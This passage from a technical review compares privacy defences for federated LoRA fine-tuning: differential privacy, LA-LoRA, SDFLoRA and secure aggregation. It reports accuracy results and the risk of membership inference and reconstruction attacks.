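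The sampling rate is now the share of clients in each round, so a client with 20 records needs no more noise than one with 20,000. Kuo and colleagues consider adding record-level noise at the client practical only when clients have many examples. They tested on Reddit comments and Flickr photographs, averaging about 34 and 8 examples per client. Noise reduced accuracy much more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Lower LoRA ranks worked better with noise, and higher ranks worked better without it.

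This approach needs many clients, because the noise has to hide a whole update. Kuo and colleagues trained with 10 Reddit users per round but calculated ε as if there were 1,000, assuming that a real federation would be that large. Three hospitals would need far more noise to get a similar guarantee. They may not need that guarantee, since Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz point out that record-level protection can be enough when each record belongs to a different patient. The server also has to be trustworthy, because it sees the updates before adding the noise.

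Differences in how much data clients hold can still cause problems. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) considers clients that send sums of gradients. The maximum length allowed for these sums may then have to be larger to suit clients with a lot of data, which increases the noise for everyone. Sending averages instead avoids very large sums but gives every client equal weight.

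### Noise and adapters: LA-LoRA and SDFLoRA

Adding noise to LoRA creates a problem of its own. If both matrices are noisy, the change to the model is

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A)=BA+BN_A+N_BA+N_BN_A.$$

The last term multiplies two sources of noise, so it grows with the square of the noise level. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* proposes LA-LoRA, where clients alternate between updating B and A, so only one matrix receives new noise at each step. Clients also smooth each noisy gradient by averaging neighbouring entries. The smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses no further information about the records.

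The main language tests used four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, with 20 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.8. An additional test on the same tasks lowered the parameter to 0.3 and gave these average accuracies:

| Method | No privacy noise | ε = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 85.89% | 84.25% | 1.64 points |
| FFA-LoRA, which trains only B | 86.75% | 85.08% | 1.67 points |
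| RoLoRA, which alternates between rounds | 87.51% | 85.78% | 1.73 points |
| LA-LoRA | 88.41% | 86.64% | 1.77 points |

LA-LoRA was the most accurate of the four methods in both conditions, and its result is the best here for federated adapters with record-level noise. But noise reduced all four methods' accuracy by about the same amount, so on these tasks LA-LoRA's advantage came from better training in general.

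On images, LA-LoRA reduced the accuracy lost to privacy noise. On CIFAR-100, noise at ε = 1 lowered ordinary LoRA's accuracy from 83.2% to 56.0%, but LA-LoRA's only from 84.2% to 74.6%. LA-LoRA still lost about 22 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

None of these clients had a very small dataset. Dividing the training data by 20 gives an average of about 3,350 examples per client for SST-2, the smallest language task, and 19,650 for MNLI, the largest. Each client joined about 20 of the 100 rounds and took 20 steps per round with batches of 16. It therefore used each SST-2 example about twice on average and only about a third of the MNLI examples, so there was little opportunity for over-fitting. With the same settings, a client with 100 examples would use each one 64 times.

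Smaller datasets need more noise for the same privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, the noise multiplier was 1.0 for SST-2 and 0.195 for MNLI, the larger dataset. By the approximation above, a client with 100 examples would need a multiplier of about 27. The server weights all clients equally, so very noisy updates from small clients would count as much as any others. The GLUE result therefore probably doesn't apply to such small clients.

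The guarantee applies to outsiders. Towards the server, the paper's formula gives a much weaker ε of 10, which does not rule out an attack that identifies nearly all members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For MNLI, the noise also seems too small for ε = 1. At a noise multiplier of 0.195, a record in the batch can shift the sum by five standard deviations of the noise. By Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz's formulas, a single step at an average client would then need a δ of about 0.0007, while the stated δ for the whole run is 0.000001. Averaging over several clients hides more from outsiders, but the SST-2 result, where accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.1%, is safer evidence than the MNLI result.

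*SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the accuracy lost to noise in another way. Each client trains two adapters, sends a noisy one to the server and keeps a noise-free one on the device. This protects accuracy on the client's own data, but publishing the private adapter would expose the records it was trained on. The shared adapter may also leak information indirectly, because each record changes the private adapter, which then changes the gradients of all the other records in the shared adapter. Limiting each record's own gradient therefore no longer limits its total influence, so record-level noise may not give the full privacy guarantee.

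### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation blocks source inference and gradient inversion aimed at a single client's update, and it need not affect accuracy. Bossy and colleagues tested an encrypted version with three clients and combined LoRA updates of about 25 million parameters in 11 seconds.

Membership inference and text extraction from the shared model remain possible, and the sum of the updates can also leak. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived a limit on how much information it gives about one client's update. For N clients that each send one gradient from a batch of size B, the limit for one round is

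$$\frac{d^{*}}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}+\frac{c}{(N-1)B},$$

where d* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary and c depends on their distribution. Both terms fall roughly as 1/N, but only the second falls as batches grow. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the leak was less than 5% of the information in a batch. It increased with the number of rounds.

The theory assumes that clients have equal amounts of similar data, and a small client may be less well hidden. Suppose 19 clients each send an average gradient over 50 records and one client sends an average over five. Averages over fewer records vary more, so the small client contributes about a third of the random variation in the sum if the server weights clients equally, but about 0.5% if it weights them by number of records.

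Secure aggregation works well with differential privacy. If the server sees only the sum, each client can add a small share of the noise, and the combined noise can still protect every client. Elkordy and colleagues note that this reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy, which would help small clients in particular.

### The measures compared

The table combines these results with the earlier sections' results on reconstruction and new tasks. Studies of privacy defences rarely test new tasks, so most entries in the last column are inferred or unknown.

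| Measure | Inference risk | Reconstruction risk | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer local epochs | Usually lower | Less memorised text, but updates can be easier to invert | Probably higher |
| Early stopping | Lower, but small clients can't time it reliably | Less memorised text | Slightly higher on shifted images |
| Regularisation | Little protection against attacks over many rounds | Depends on the method; NEFTune did not help | Unknown |
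| CSVAR | Lower: AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.70 | Much lower in one attack | Unknown |
| LoRA at low rank | Little direct evidence | Up to ten times less memorised text; a dishonest server can still invert updates | Mixed results |
| Training the output layer first | Unknown | Unknown | Higher on shifted images |
| Record-level differential privacy | Limited for each record, at a high cost for small clients | Lower with enough noise | Probably lower |
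| Client-level differential privacy | Limited for each client, if there are many | Lower from the shared model; the server still sees updates | Probably lower |
| Secure aggregation | No source inference from single updates; membership inference still possible | No inversion of single updates; extraction from the shared model still possible | No change |
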